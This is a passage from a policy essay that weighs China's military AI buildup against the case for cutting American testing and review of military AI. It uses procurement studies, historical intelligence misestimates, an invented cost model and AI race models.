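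China has three aircraft carriers and aims to have nine by 2035. In its previous survey, the Pentagon counted more than 370 Chinese warships and submarines, the largest navy in the world by number of vessels. The Pentagon now thinks Chinese missiles and aircraft could probably strike effectively as far as 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland. It also thinks China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

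China announced a defence budget of about $231 billion for 2024. The Pentagon put the real total at $304 billion to $377 billion, because the official figure leaves out some military research, among other things. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China spent about $314 billion that year and the United States about $997 billion. But the United States spends much of its total on pay, health care and bases around the world. A Washington consultancy found that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*.

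Numbers of ships and missiles also don't show how well the PLA would fight. It has not fought a war in decades, and Chinese commentators call the possible effects of this "peace disease." *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examined whether the PLA is ready for battle, partly through interviews with American, Japanese, Indian and other personnel who have encountered it at sea, in the air and on land.

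China's naval buildup is a good reason for the United States to worry about a war over Taiwan, and perhaps to buy more missiles or cheap drones, but it doesn't show how much AI the ships carry. A country could double its fleet without putting any machine-learning models on board, or add excellent targeting software to the fleet it already has.

### Laboratories, factories and chips

China's AI industry is strong. The Pentagon says Chinese developers narrowed the gap with the leading American language models during 2024. Their main handicap was a shortage of the most powerful chips, which they reduced in several ways. The AI company DeepSeek and its parent stockpiled about 50,000 advanced Nvidia processors. Huawei used shell companies to obtain about two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC after the United States restricted sales.

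The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a different Chinese advantage. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, and factories can run them without the best chips. Each factory that does so produces more data about physical work, which its owners can use to improve their systems. American controls on chips for training large models do little to stop this.

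The PLA can draw on all of this through military-civil fusion, a policy of moving technology and resources between civilian organisations and the armed forces. Chinese military researchers have also used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This can be a cheap way to acquire some of a stronger model's abilities. The Pentagon would not prevent it by fielding AI faster, because the researchers only need access to the commercial product.

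A strong AI industry makes rapid military adoption possible but doesn't guarantee it. The United States has the leading AI companies, yet its defence officials often complain that the military is slow to use those companies' products.

### What "intelligentized warfare" means

Chinese planners describe military modernization in three stages. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, defines mechanization as fielding modern equipment, informatization as connecting that equipment through networks, and intelligentization as adding AI, big data and other new technologies throughout the force. For example, a mechanized unit has a modern missile launcher, and an informatized one receives a target's coordinates over a network. In an intelligentized force, software might find a ship in satellite images, predict where it is heading and propose which launcher should fire.

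The PLA aims to accelerate mechanization, informatization (adopting networked information systems) and intelligentization (adopting AI) at the same time by 2027. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank RAND, describes AI as increasingly central to China's ambition to match or surpass the American military by mid-century. It draws on more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals and on senior officers' public statements.

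The phrase "intelligentized warfare" can make a plan sound like an accomplishment. The Pentagon assessed that in 2024 the PLA was still working out the theory and doctrine for this kind of warfare and experimenting with different tools. Pentagon officials describe their own plans in a similar way. A Chinese analyst who read only Hegseth's January memorandum might conclude that American AI agents already run attacks from start to finish, when the memorandum ordered a project to develop them.

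### What the PLA is trying to buy

Procurement records are better evidence than slogans because they show what a military requests and spends money on. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published several studies of such records.

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* identifies 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. It estimates that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Command systems and automated targeting software were the least common purchases among the report's seven categories, and most of those seemed meant to support a person's decision. The PLA more often bought AI for tasks such as intelligence analysis and predicting when equipment would need repair. The report found no sign in these public contracts of a focus on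 lethal autonomous weapons or automated nuclear launch.

A later study suggests a much broader effort. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The winners included 1,560 different organisations. Of the 338 that had won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. But eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

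The second study's 2,857 awards in two years are about four times as many per year as the first study's 343. Part of that difference may come from the method rather than from growth, because the first study counted equipment contracts and the second counted award notices.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA issues these requests earlier in the buying process to tell potential suppliers what it wants. It was seeking AI for every domain of war, including decision-support systems for commanders and software to combine data from many sensors. Many requests set short deadlines to allow quick and fairly cheap trials, as The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* noted. This is probably the best public evidence for the American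 argument about speed. It suggests the PLA is willing to try what is already available and improve it later, much as Hegseth wants the Pentagon to do.

More recent requests involve large language models. In August 2025, a PLA unit asked for a system built on a DeepSeek model that could translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for DeepSeek-based software to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes both requests and concludes that the PLA is experimenting with language models across many military tasks.

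#### From a request to a working system

A procurement request shows that someone in the PLA wants a system, and a contract award shows that a supplier has promised one, but neither shows that the supplier delivered it, that it worked or that troops now depend on it. This is a bigger problem in China than it might be elsewhere because corruption has affected military procurement there. In March 2024 He Weidong, then one of the PLA's most senior generals, criticised poor-quality equipment and false reports to the leadership. He later disappeared from public view and was reportedly detained in a corruption inquiry. The PLA also barred a private company from bidding for a year because it had submitted falsified documents. The company had won some of the PLA's largest DeepSeek contracts.

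Procurement records can also make China look weaker than it is. The PLA doesn't publish its most sensitive purchases, which may include its best targeting software and most autonomous weapons. The public contracts from 2020 include no killer robots, but that is only mild evidence that China wasn't buying any.

More importantly, these studies don't measure how quickly military AI enters use. To compare China with the United States, we would need to know how many months pass between a contract and regular use by an ordinary unit, and how much of that time is spent on testing. Neither figure appears to be public. The closest available evidence is the short deadlines in procurement requests, but military suppliers everywhere miss deadlines.

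### What Chinese forces appear to use

The Pentagon describes the AI that China has in service more modestly than its leaders do in speeches. Chinese manufacturers advertised several drones and other unmanned systems under development that supposedly used AI to navigate and coordinate. People still generally had to program fixed targets, steer the machines remotely or give them extensive instructions. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, exhibitors showed launch pods for drone swarms and a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter meant to control accompanying drones. The Pentagon judged that the AI features on display were either aspirations or modest abilities for narrow tasks.

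That was two years ago, and AI has improved greatly since then. The 2025 requests for DeepSeek-based tools suggest that the PLA is aware of this improvement. It also has working drone swarms in development, some designed to identify and track targets and coordinate attacks. AI and unmanned systems increasingly appear in Chinese military exercises, partly because PLA officers have been studying the war in Ukraine.

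The evidence that China is using AI is stronger in hacking, because investigators can examine an attack on an American network but can't inspect the software in a Chinese command post. The Pentagon says that by 2024 Chinese state-linked hackers had used AI to study networks, to help trick people into giving them access and to refine their commands. Such attacks are a reason to move quickly on cyber defence, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover anyway.

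### What Chinese officers and scholars worry about

Chinese military experts often write that China is behind the United States in military AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviews 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these writers thought AI gave China an unusual chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but many also worried that the PLA was slower than the American military to develop and field it. Sam Bresnick, who wrote the study, told the Lawfare podcast that some of them feared the gap was widening.

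Several Chinese defence experts doubted that the PLA could make AI that operators could trust, protect its networks or keep communications working in an intense war. They criticised its high-end sensors and how it collects, manages and analyses military data. According to CSET's *Key Takeaways China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, they also thought its technical standards and its testing and evaluation were too weak. The Pentagon would find these obstacles familiar. The experts wanted more testing and saw the lack of it as one of the things holding China back.

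The PLA's style of command may be another obstacle. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick suggested that centralised decision-making could limit the value of decision-support software, and questioned whether the PLA has enough skilled staff. If software spots a fleeting target but the officer who sees it has to ask several superiors for permission, much of the time saved is lost. The Communist Party also has reason to be wary of machines or junior officers acting on their own, because it insists on firm control of the armed forces.

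Distrust of their own officers also gives China's leaders a reason to want more AI in command. By early 2025, eight of the 42 military members chosen for the party's Central Committee in 2022 had lost their posts or were under investigation. A leader who doubts his generals' competence or honesty might prefer software that reports directly to him. It isn't clear which motive is stronger, and a leader could easily have both.

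These articles were written before the recent boom in language models, so some of their technical complaints may be out of date. They also have biases. An engineer who wants a bigger budget has a reason to say that China is falling behind, as an American contractor does, and officers publishing in Chinese journals must be careful what they say about the leadership. Still, the complaints about data and testing are specific, and it is hard to see why Chinese authors would invent them to reassure Americans, who were not their intended readers.

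### Do China's leaders disregard human oversight?

The Pentagon describes AI as a tool of social control in China, which supports Trump's complaint that rivals have little regard for civil liberties. His complaint that they also neglect human oversight is harder to establish.

Many of the 59 articles called for trustworthy military AI, which CSET's researchers noted contradicts some American accounts. The PLA's newspaper has said for years that AI can't replace commanders. But Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubted that the PLA could go on keeping this promise under Xi Jinping, China's leader.

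China's government has taken a similar public position on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The Pentagon treated this as an exception to China's general refusal to discuss reducing nuclear risk.

Chinese diplomats have been more careful about conventional weapons. In 2018 they told a United Nations meeting that they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper they described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their mission, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate and able to evolve on their own in unexpected ways. Hardly any weapon a military would want to buy has all five features. A tank-hunting drone with a working off switch would not fit this description, although it could still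 be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. China joined a general call for responsible military AI at The Hague in 2023, but declined to endorse a more detailed document in Seoul a year later.

China's diplomats therefore support human control in principle while leaving the PLA considerable freedom. That doesn't prove China disregards oversight, and the United States also opposes a ban. China has no known public equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't tell which officials must approve an autonomous weapon or what tests it must pass. If the Chinese experts are right about weak testing, some PLA systems may reach troops with less scrutiny than American ones. The PLA would then get them sooner, but its commanders would know less about when they fail.

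Some Chinese scholars argue that every army will have to adopt AI despite its safety and reliability problems. American officials make much the same argument about China, and a security dilemma can develop when both sides reason this way.

### Russia's V2U drone

Russia has a smaller AI industry than China, but it is fighting a large war, and Ukrainian engineers can take apart the Russian weapons that land in Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone called the V2U, which it said could use AI to search for and select targets on its own. The drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, so jamming satellite navigation doesn't necessarily stop it. The Ukrainians found that it ran on a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia processor.

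If that account is right, the V2U meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and Russia has used it in combat. Captured hardware is much better evidence than an air show display or a request for proposals. An onboard computer can show what a drone might be able to do, but it doesn't show how often the drone chooses a target without an operator or how often it chooses the wrong one. Ukraine also has an interest in drawing attention to Western parts in Russian weapons. There seems to be no reliable public count of the V2U's autonomous attacks or of its mistakes.

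The drone is a fair reason to defend against autonomous weapons soon. It is weaker evidence of how fast China is adopting military AI. China supplied some of the drone's components but lacks Russia's experience of using such weapons in war.

### How wrong can estimates of a rival be?

American intelligence agencies have both greatly overestimated and greatly underestimated rivals in the past. The figures below compare three well-known forecasts with what analysts later learned.

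| Forecast | Predicted | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet heavy bombers, forecast in 1956 | About 800 by mid-1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles, forecast in 1958 | 500 by 1961 or 1962 | About four operational launchers in 1961 |
| Chinese nuclear warheads, forecast in 2020 | Double the low 200s by about 2030 | Low 600s by the end of 2024 |

The "bomber gap" arose partly from a July 1955 air show in Moscow, where Soviet bombers flew past foreign observers, then apparently circled out of sight and flew past again, making the fleet look larger than it was. Analysts also estimated how many bombers Soviet factories could build and wrongly assumed that the Soviet government would want that many. American U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union, which began in 1956, revealed far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied.

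The United States also overestimated the Soviet missile force. The Soviet Union showed that it could build a very powerful rocket when it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his country was mass-producing missiles. American analysts knew little about the actual number of launch sites, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, with pictures from the new Corona satellites, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. That was still too high, and the United States had more launchers than the Soviet Union. Kennedy's administration nevertheless continued a large missile programme, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

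Forecasters made the opposite mistake with China's nuclear warheads and predicted too little growth. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the stockpile to double within a decade, but it roughly tripled in about four years, so anyone who had argued that the Pentagon was exaggerating the Chinese nuclear threat would have been badly wrong. In 2021 independent researchers using commercial satellite pictures found large new fields of missile silos in China's western deserts. Forecasters had given too much weight to China's decades of keeping a small nuclear force.

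The evidence about Chinese AI has some of the same weaknesses as the evidence behind the bomber and missile gaps. Air shows display prototypes, industrial strength shows what China could build, and official slogans describe what its leaders want. Even together, these don't show that Chinese troops already have the systems. But the warhead case is a reason not to assume that the PLA will remain behind because its experts were complaining in 2022.

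AI is also harder to count than bombers. Analysts can't photograph a planning model from space, and once the PLA has a good one, it could send copies to many headquarters within days. Even counts of large objects can be confusing. In one part of its latest survey, the Pentagon reported that China had more than 359 surveillance satellites in January 2024, and in another, it reported 67 launches that year and a total of more than 500. The two passages may use different definitions, but if satellites are that hard to count consistently, any claim that China is a year ahead or behind in military AI deserves considerable suspicion.

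Officials with access to secret intelligence may know much more than the public about the systems Chinese units use. They could be right that China is moving faster than its public contracts suggest. But the estimates of 800 bombers and 500 missiles were also secret, so secrecy is not a good reason to accept a forecast without asking what it is based on.

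## When does a rival's buildup make less review the rational choice?

A rival's buildup usually raises both the expected harm from delay and the expected harm from a faulty system. It makes shorter review rational when the harm from delay rises by a larger proportion. If the more alarming estimates are right and the PLA is fielding useful AI faster than its public contracts suggest, American officials have good reason to hurry, but they still have to decide how much testing and legal checking to give up.

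### The argument for speed

People who want faster fielding rarely set out their whole argument in one place. In its strongest form, it has five premises:

1. Rivals are gaining military strength from AI.
2. A country that adopts AI late could lose a war, or tempt a rival to start one.
3. Review delays adoption.
4. Forces learn to use AI well, and find its faults, mainly by using it.
5. The harm from delay is greater than the harm from the errors that review would catch.

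If all five are true, the argument goes, the United States should review military AI less.

In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS warned that more determined competitors will eclipse the American military if the Pentagon adapts too slowly, because drones and AI won't give the United States the kind of lead it once had in stealth and precision weapons. Scharre is also a well-known critic of rushed fielding, so a person can accept that rivals may overtake the American military and still want thorough tests.

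In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article for the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) argues that China is planning around Western review, hoping to act while Western forces are still completing human approvals, certification and audits. He cites Wang Ronghui, who wrote in the PLA's newspaper about "dissipative warfare", meaning the creation of disorder in an enemy's military, political and economic systems. Ruzic's argument mixes up how quickly forces can field a system with how quickly they can make decisions in battle. Certifying a system in peacetime doesn't slow an officer down in battle, though slow certification could delay a fix for a new enemy tactic. Ruzic also concedes that he had to deduce much of his account of China from public signs, because its institutions are opaque.

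*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses tanks to illustrate the danger of late adoption. Britain introduced them in the First World War, but Germany adopted them more systematically and had overtaken Britain by the Second. Since Britain fielded tanks first, the example supports adopting new weapons thoroughly more than it supports fielding them early.

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives a more practical reason to start now. To build autonomous drones in large numbers, American companies would need substitutes for Chinese parts, and those substitutes don't yet exist. The armed forces would also have to rewrite their doctrine and reorganise their training and supply. If both wait until a major war begins, they may not have time. Steckler also mentions Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey's claim that an AI arsenal could prevent a third world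 war. Deterrence depends on what the rival believes, so a badly tested weapon may deter as well as a well-tested one until it fails in public.

Many people argue that review delays adoption, but it takes evidence to show how much of the delay comes from review. SCSP's *Offset X Evolved* (2025), which draws on the views of more than a hundred officials and outside experts, describes American and allied defence institutions and processes as slow to adapt. Ruzic writes that Western programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, and he thinks their many review gates make them less responsive. Steckler lists eight barriers to military AI, and testing and oversight are only two of them. The others include immature technology, weak industry and a reluctance to change.

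Ruzic also makes the best case for learning by use. Russia's Lancet is a drone that circles until it finds a target, and it costs about $30,000 to $35,000. Open-source trackers counted roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024. When Russian operators complain about its range, warhead or communications, the manufacturer's engineers respond within weeks. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to imitate this kind of cycle, and in January he told it to "weaponize learning speed".

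But the Lancet's record is hard to judge. The claim that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets comes from Russia, and Ruzic acknowledges that secrecy makes the drone's failure rate difficult to verify. He also says peacetime armies can't reproduce Ukraine's fast wartime system, which depends on a threat to the country's existence. An American unit that receives a drone early can learn to fly and repair it, but in peacetime no enemy is trying to jam the drone, so the unit learns less in a month than a Ukrainian one would.

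Hegseth is the most prominent defender of the last premise, that delay does more harm than error. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief buyer, made a similar claim in 2020: "The only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it." Neither offered an estimate to support the claim. The argument depends heavily on this premise, because someone could accept the other four and still conclude that every test is worth its time.

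Officials choose whether to spend another month on testing, which may change the chance of losing a war only slightly and the chance of a serious fault a great deal. The premise also overlooks these probabilities by treating the decision as a choice between losing a war and losing a few drones to a software fault, which would be far less harmful.

### A worked illustration

The following illustration is the author's own, and its numbers are invented. Let t be the number of months of review before fielding. Each month of delay has an expected cost of a. Without review, the system has a chance p of failing seriously, and such a failure does harm F. Review finds faults at a rate k, which leaves a chance of failure of p·e^(−kt) after t months. The expected loss is then

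a·t + p·F·e^(−kt)

The cost of delay rises with each month of review, while the expected harm from failure falls. The total is smallest at the point where another month would save only as much as it costs, which is

t = ln(kpF/a)/k

If kpF is no larger than a, even the first month isn't worth its cost, and officials should field the system at once.

Suppose a = 0.5, p = 0.3, F = 100 and k = 0.25. The units could be lives or dollars, as long as they are the same for delay and failure. Fielding at once would lose 30 on average, because there is a 30% chance of losing 100. Each month of review removes about 22% of the remaining risk. The best time to stop reviewing is after about 10.8 months, when the chance of failure is down to 2%. The expected loss from delay and failure together is then about 7.4.

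Suppose a rival's buildup doubles the harm from each month of delay (a). The best review then shortens from 10.8 months to about 8.1, as defenders of speed would expect. But a stronger rival can also make a failure more harmful. A fleet whose defensive software crashes is in much more danger if the enemy has hundreds of missiles than if it has ten. If the harm from a failure (F) doubles along with a, the best review returns to 10.8 months. A capable enemy will also try to cause failures. Steckler notes reports that China is training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting data and exploiting weaknesses in algorithms.

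| Situation | a | F | k | Best length of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 100 | 0.25 | 10.8 months |
| Delay costs twice as much | 1 | 100 | 0.25 | 8.1 months |
| Delay and failure both cost twice as much | 1 | 200 | 0.25 | 10.8 months |
| Delay costs 15 times as much | 7.5 | 100 | 0.25 | None |
| Review finds very little | 0.5 | 100 | 0.01 | None |
| Review finds faults twice as fast | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 6.8 months |

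With these numbers, dropping review altogether makes sense only when the cost of a month's delay reaches at least 7.5, or 15 times its starting value. If that cost rises modestly, keeping too much review does much less harm than abolishing it. For example, if the cost doubles and officials keep the old schedule of 10.8 months, their expected loss is 12.8, compared with 12.1 at the new optimum and 30 with no review. Once the cost exceeds about 2.6, roughly five times its starting value, keeping the old schedule is worse than dropping review, but a shorter review is still better than none until the cost reaches 7.5.

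A review that removes only 1% of the remaining risk each month reduces the expected loss by about 0.3 in its first month but adds 0.5. Officials should drop it no matter how weak the rival is. Requiring a second copy of a security form that another office has already checked is probably an example. Doubling the rate at which review finds faults shortens the best review to 6.8 months and cuts the expected loss from 7.4 to 4.4, so the system arrives sooner and with fewer faults.

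The same formula can cover the case for learning by use. Suppose officials give a new system to one small unit, where a failure could do harm of 6 instead of 100, and each month without the trial still loses learning worth 0.5. The trial should then begin at once, but reviewing the system for months before the rest of the army receives it could still be worthwhile.

#### What the illustration leaves out

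Nobody has published measurements of a, p, F or k for any American military AI system, so the formula can't be used to calculate how long a real review should last. It does show which quantities an official would have to estimate before concluding that a rival's strength justifies less review.

The harm from delaying a weapon is also unlikely to be the same every month. Not having it may matter very little for years and then a great deal in the first week of a war. Review adds no delay if the system would have been waiting for parts or trained operators anyway.

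Testers won't find faults at a steady rate either, since they usually find the easy ones first. Some faults appear only when an enemy does something unexpected. p should include only faults that review could find, because review can't reduce the risk from the others. Early testing also helps officials learn how large p is, a benefit the formula leaves out. If the first month turns up almost nothing, they might sensibly stop sooner than planned.

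An official might also leave some of the harm out of F, because a planning tool that gets civilians killed or damages an ally's trust may have little effect on its own programme. Finally, the formula holds the rival's behaviour fixed, which is unrealistic if China watches what the United States fields and responds.

### If the rival responds

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) defines the security dilemma as a problem in which policies that make one state more secure tend to make others less secure. If the United States shortens its reviews to gain six months on China, China may shorten its own. Both countries then have less reliable weapons, and neither has gained much time on the other.

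Suppose, in the same illustration, that each country loses 1 for every month of its own delay but gains 0.75 for every month the other waits, so each loses only 0.25 for a month when both wait. If each decided alone, it would choose the 8.1 months in the table and have an expected loss of about 6.0. If both reviewed their systems for 13.6 months, each would lose only 4.4. But if one country kept to 13.6 months, the other could lose even less by going back to 8.1, so neither has a reason to review for longer on its own.

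This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also describes the AI arms race this way. In its model, a country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows the growth of capability. Each country then does less safety work than would be best for both. The assumption that safety work slows capability growth is doubtful for some military testing, since a drone that troops don't trust adds little to their strength.

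In the example, 8.1 months of review remains the United States' best choice whatever China does, so the dilemma doesn't show that it should review more on its own. Longer review would benefit the United States only if the two countries had an agreement that each could check, or if American restraint influenced Chinese behaviour in some other way.

According to Jervis, the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Jammers around an American airfield are fairly easy to recognise as defensive. Planning software is much harder to classify, because the same model could help an officer defend an island or invade one, and foreign analysts can't inspect it. A Chinese official who sees the Pentagon adopting such software quickly might reasonably assume it is meant for attack.

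Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did. On this basis he favoured building, but he never considered that neither country might build. Hegseth's January memorandum has the same gap. He weighed the risk of being slow against the risk of imperfect systems, but didn't ask how rivals would respond to American speed or whether both sides might gain from slowing down.

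Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who pointed out that making a rival less secure isn't always bad. It may deter the rival from attacking, and competing can be rational even if the rival arms in return. A country with better technology and more money might be better off after both sides have responded. An American official could take the security dilemma seriously and still decide to compete, but would have to count China's likely response among the disadvantages.

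### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

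A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's equilibrium is the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

The table applies the model's formulas to two teams. When μ is larger, skill matters more and cutting corners helps less.

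| Chance of disaster | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing, even about themselves, because none of them can tell whether taking a risk would change the outcome. Once each team knows its own capability, learning about its rivals can raise or lower the risk, depending on enmity and how much skill matters.

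When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead and all of them when it is far enough ahead. This counts against Hegseth's version of the case for speed, in which the United States already leads and must move faster to stay ahead, because in the model a large and visible lead is a reason to take more care. A rival's buildup makes the leader less careful mainly by narrowing its lead.

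These percentages are not forecasts of military accidents. The model covers a single race, the team with the highest score always wins, and only the winner's safety matters. Armies field thousands of systems over many years, and most failures hurt one unit or the people near it rather than every country at once.

#### How much a small lead matters

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped the assumption that the state with the higher score always wins. In their model, a higher score only improves a state's chances, and how much depends on what they call decisiveness. Luck and other resources can easily outweigh a small lead if decisiveness is low, but even a tiny lead wins if it is very high.

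They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous because states gain more by cutting corners. They also found that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except when decisiveness is high. Two states compete less if they learn that one is far ahead, but may drop their precautions to get ahead if they learn they are nearly level. In one of their examples, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge when the decisiveness parameter exceeds about 6.

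Defenders of speed face a problem whether a short lead in military AI matters a lot or a little. If a few months' lead could decide a war, cutting review gains a lot, but China has the same incentive to cut it, and the race becomes more dangerous for both countries. If a war over Taiwan would depend mostly on missiles, ships, geography and supplies, a few months' lead in planning software gains little, so there is less reason to give up testing for it. The second case seems more likely for most of the systems the Pentagon is buying now, although it is hard to be confident about AI that doesn't exist yet.

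In the original model, only the winner's precautions affected the risk. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect it too, both sides took fewer precautions, since each bore the full burden of its own caution but shared the benefit. That version fits military AI better, because China and the United States will both deploy whatever they build.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with past races, including the missile gap. They suggest the United States might have taken less risk if Soviet leaders had shown what they really had. But the American buildup continued after the intelligence agencies corrected their estimate, so better information wasn't enough to stop it. The researchers also chose their historical cases to explain the model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is correct.

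A state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close may gamble on an unsafe version as its only chance of winning. Many Chinese experts have described their country as a capable laggard. If they are right, an American sprint could push the PLA towards fielding systems it would otherwise have kept testing.

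In the same model, safety research can raise the total risk, because making a technology somewhat safer can lead states to use versions they would have avoided before. The Pentagon might, for example, give a drone a reliable abort function and then send it into crowded areas where commanders would never have used the old one.

#### Models from 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent models concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The possible gains and the possible disaster are both much larger than with drones or planning tools. Several models cast doubt on whether racing is in a country's own interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) assumes, as many people who want to race do, that states are rational, care most about survival and know that superintelligence could give a decisive advantage. It concludes that the race is self-defeating.

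*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race or accept a moratorium. A country that loses safely still gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is small, losing safely is nearly as good as winning, so a country has little reason to accept extra danger. As W approaches 1, losing safely becomes almost worthless and racing becomes more tempting. Hegseth's talk of "dominance" implies a large W, but he would need to show that coming second would be that bad for most military software.

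*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models safety as improving over time on the same kind of curve as the worked illustration, so early months of research help more than later ones. It assumes both countries learn at the same fixed speed and suggests, as an extension, letting them invest in learning faster. This extension matters a great deal for military review because a government can learn faster by hiring more testers or building a better test range, without waiting for its rival to agree.

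Another model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), includes a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which rivals can't observe the capability. Software that an army develops in secret is similarly hard to observe. China can't reward the Pentagon for a careful review it doesn't know about, so restraint is harder to sustain even if both governments want it.

### Danzig on superiority and accidents

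Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, made his objection to the case for speed without a formal model. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepted that the American military has strong reasons to seek better technology than its opponents, but argued that superiority is not the same as security. Deterrence works by changing an enemy's intentions, so it can't prevent a software fault.

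Danzig argued that after the United States succeeds, other countries copy or steal the new technology, often soon after it appears, and may spend less on safety. American forces then face more complex systems, some with careless owners, that interact in ways nobody planned. He therefore expected the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control, even if it made an attack less likely.

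Officials should value a lead less if a rival can soon copy the system. If China can copy a system within a year, fielding it three months early gives an advantage for only part of that year, while the risk from both sides having such systems may last for decades. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018) reported that Jason Matheny, then head of the US intelligence agencies' advanced research organisation, used a checklist before starting new programmes to consider how long a major rival would need to turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret developing it if someone stole it, and how foreign intelligence might misread the programme. None of these questions requires a long test campaign, and none is among the main items that senior reviewers must check under Directive 3000.09.

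Danzig acknowledged that nobody can reliably estimate the risks he described, which weakens his argument. A defender of speed can reply that China's missiles are visible and its navy is growing, while the accidents are speculative. That is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know that accidents are the bigger danger. But officials can't reliably estimate the benefit of fielding a system three months sooner either, and testing is one of the few ways to find out whether a suspected fault is real.

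He also warned that military tests can't fully reproduce what an enemy will do, because the enemy will try to surprise the other side. This supports his recommendation to design systems that fail gently and recover quickly. It also partly supports his opponents, because a fault that no test can find is not a reason to test more before fielding.

### Scharre and the race to the bottom

Scharre agrees that the United States is competing with China in military AI, but he thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for it. Scholars usually reserve that term for unusually fast growth in military spending, often above 10% a year. By one estimate, the Pentagon's AI research in 2020 came to $5 billion, about 0.7% of its budget. The figure is now old, but his main concern was how officials behave when they believe they are in a race.

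*Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) argues that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that the country will fall behind. The article calls this a race to the bottom on safety. American officials shorten their tests because they think China is shortening its own, Chinese officials do the same, and each side's haste confirms the other's fears. This can happen even if both sides are wrong about each other.

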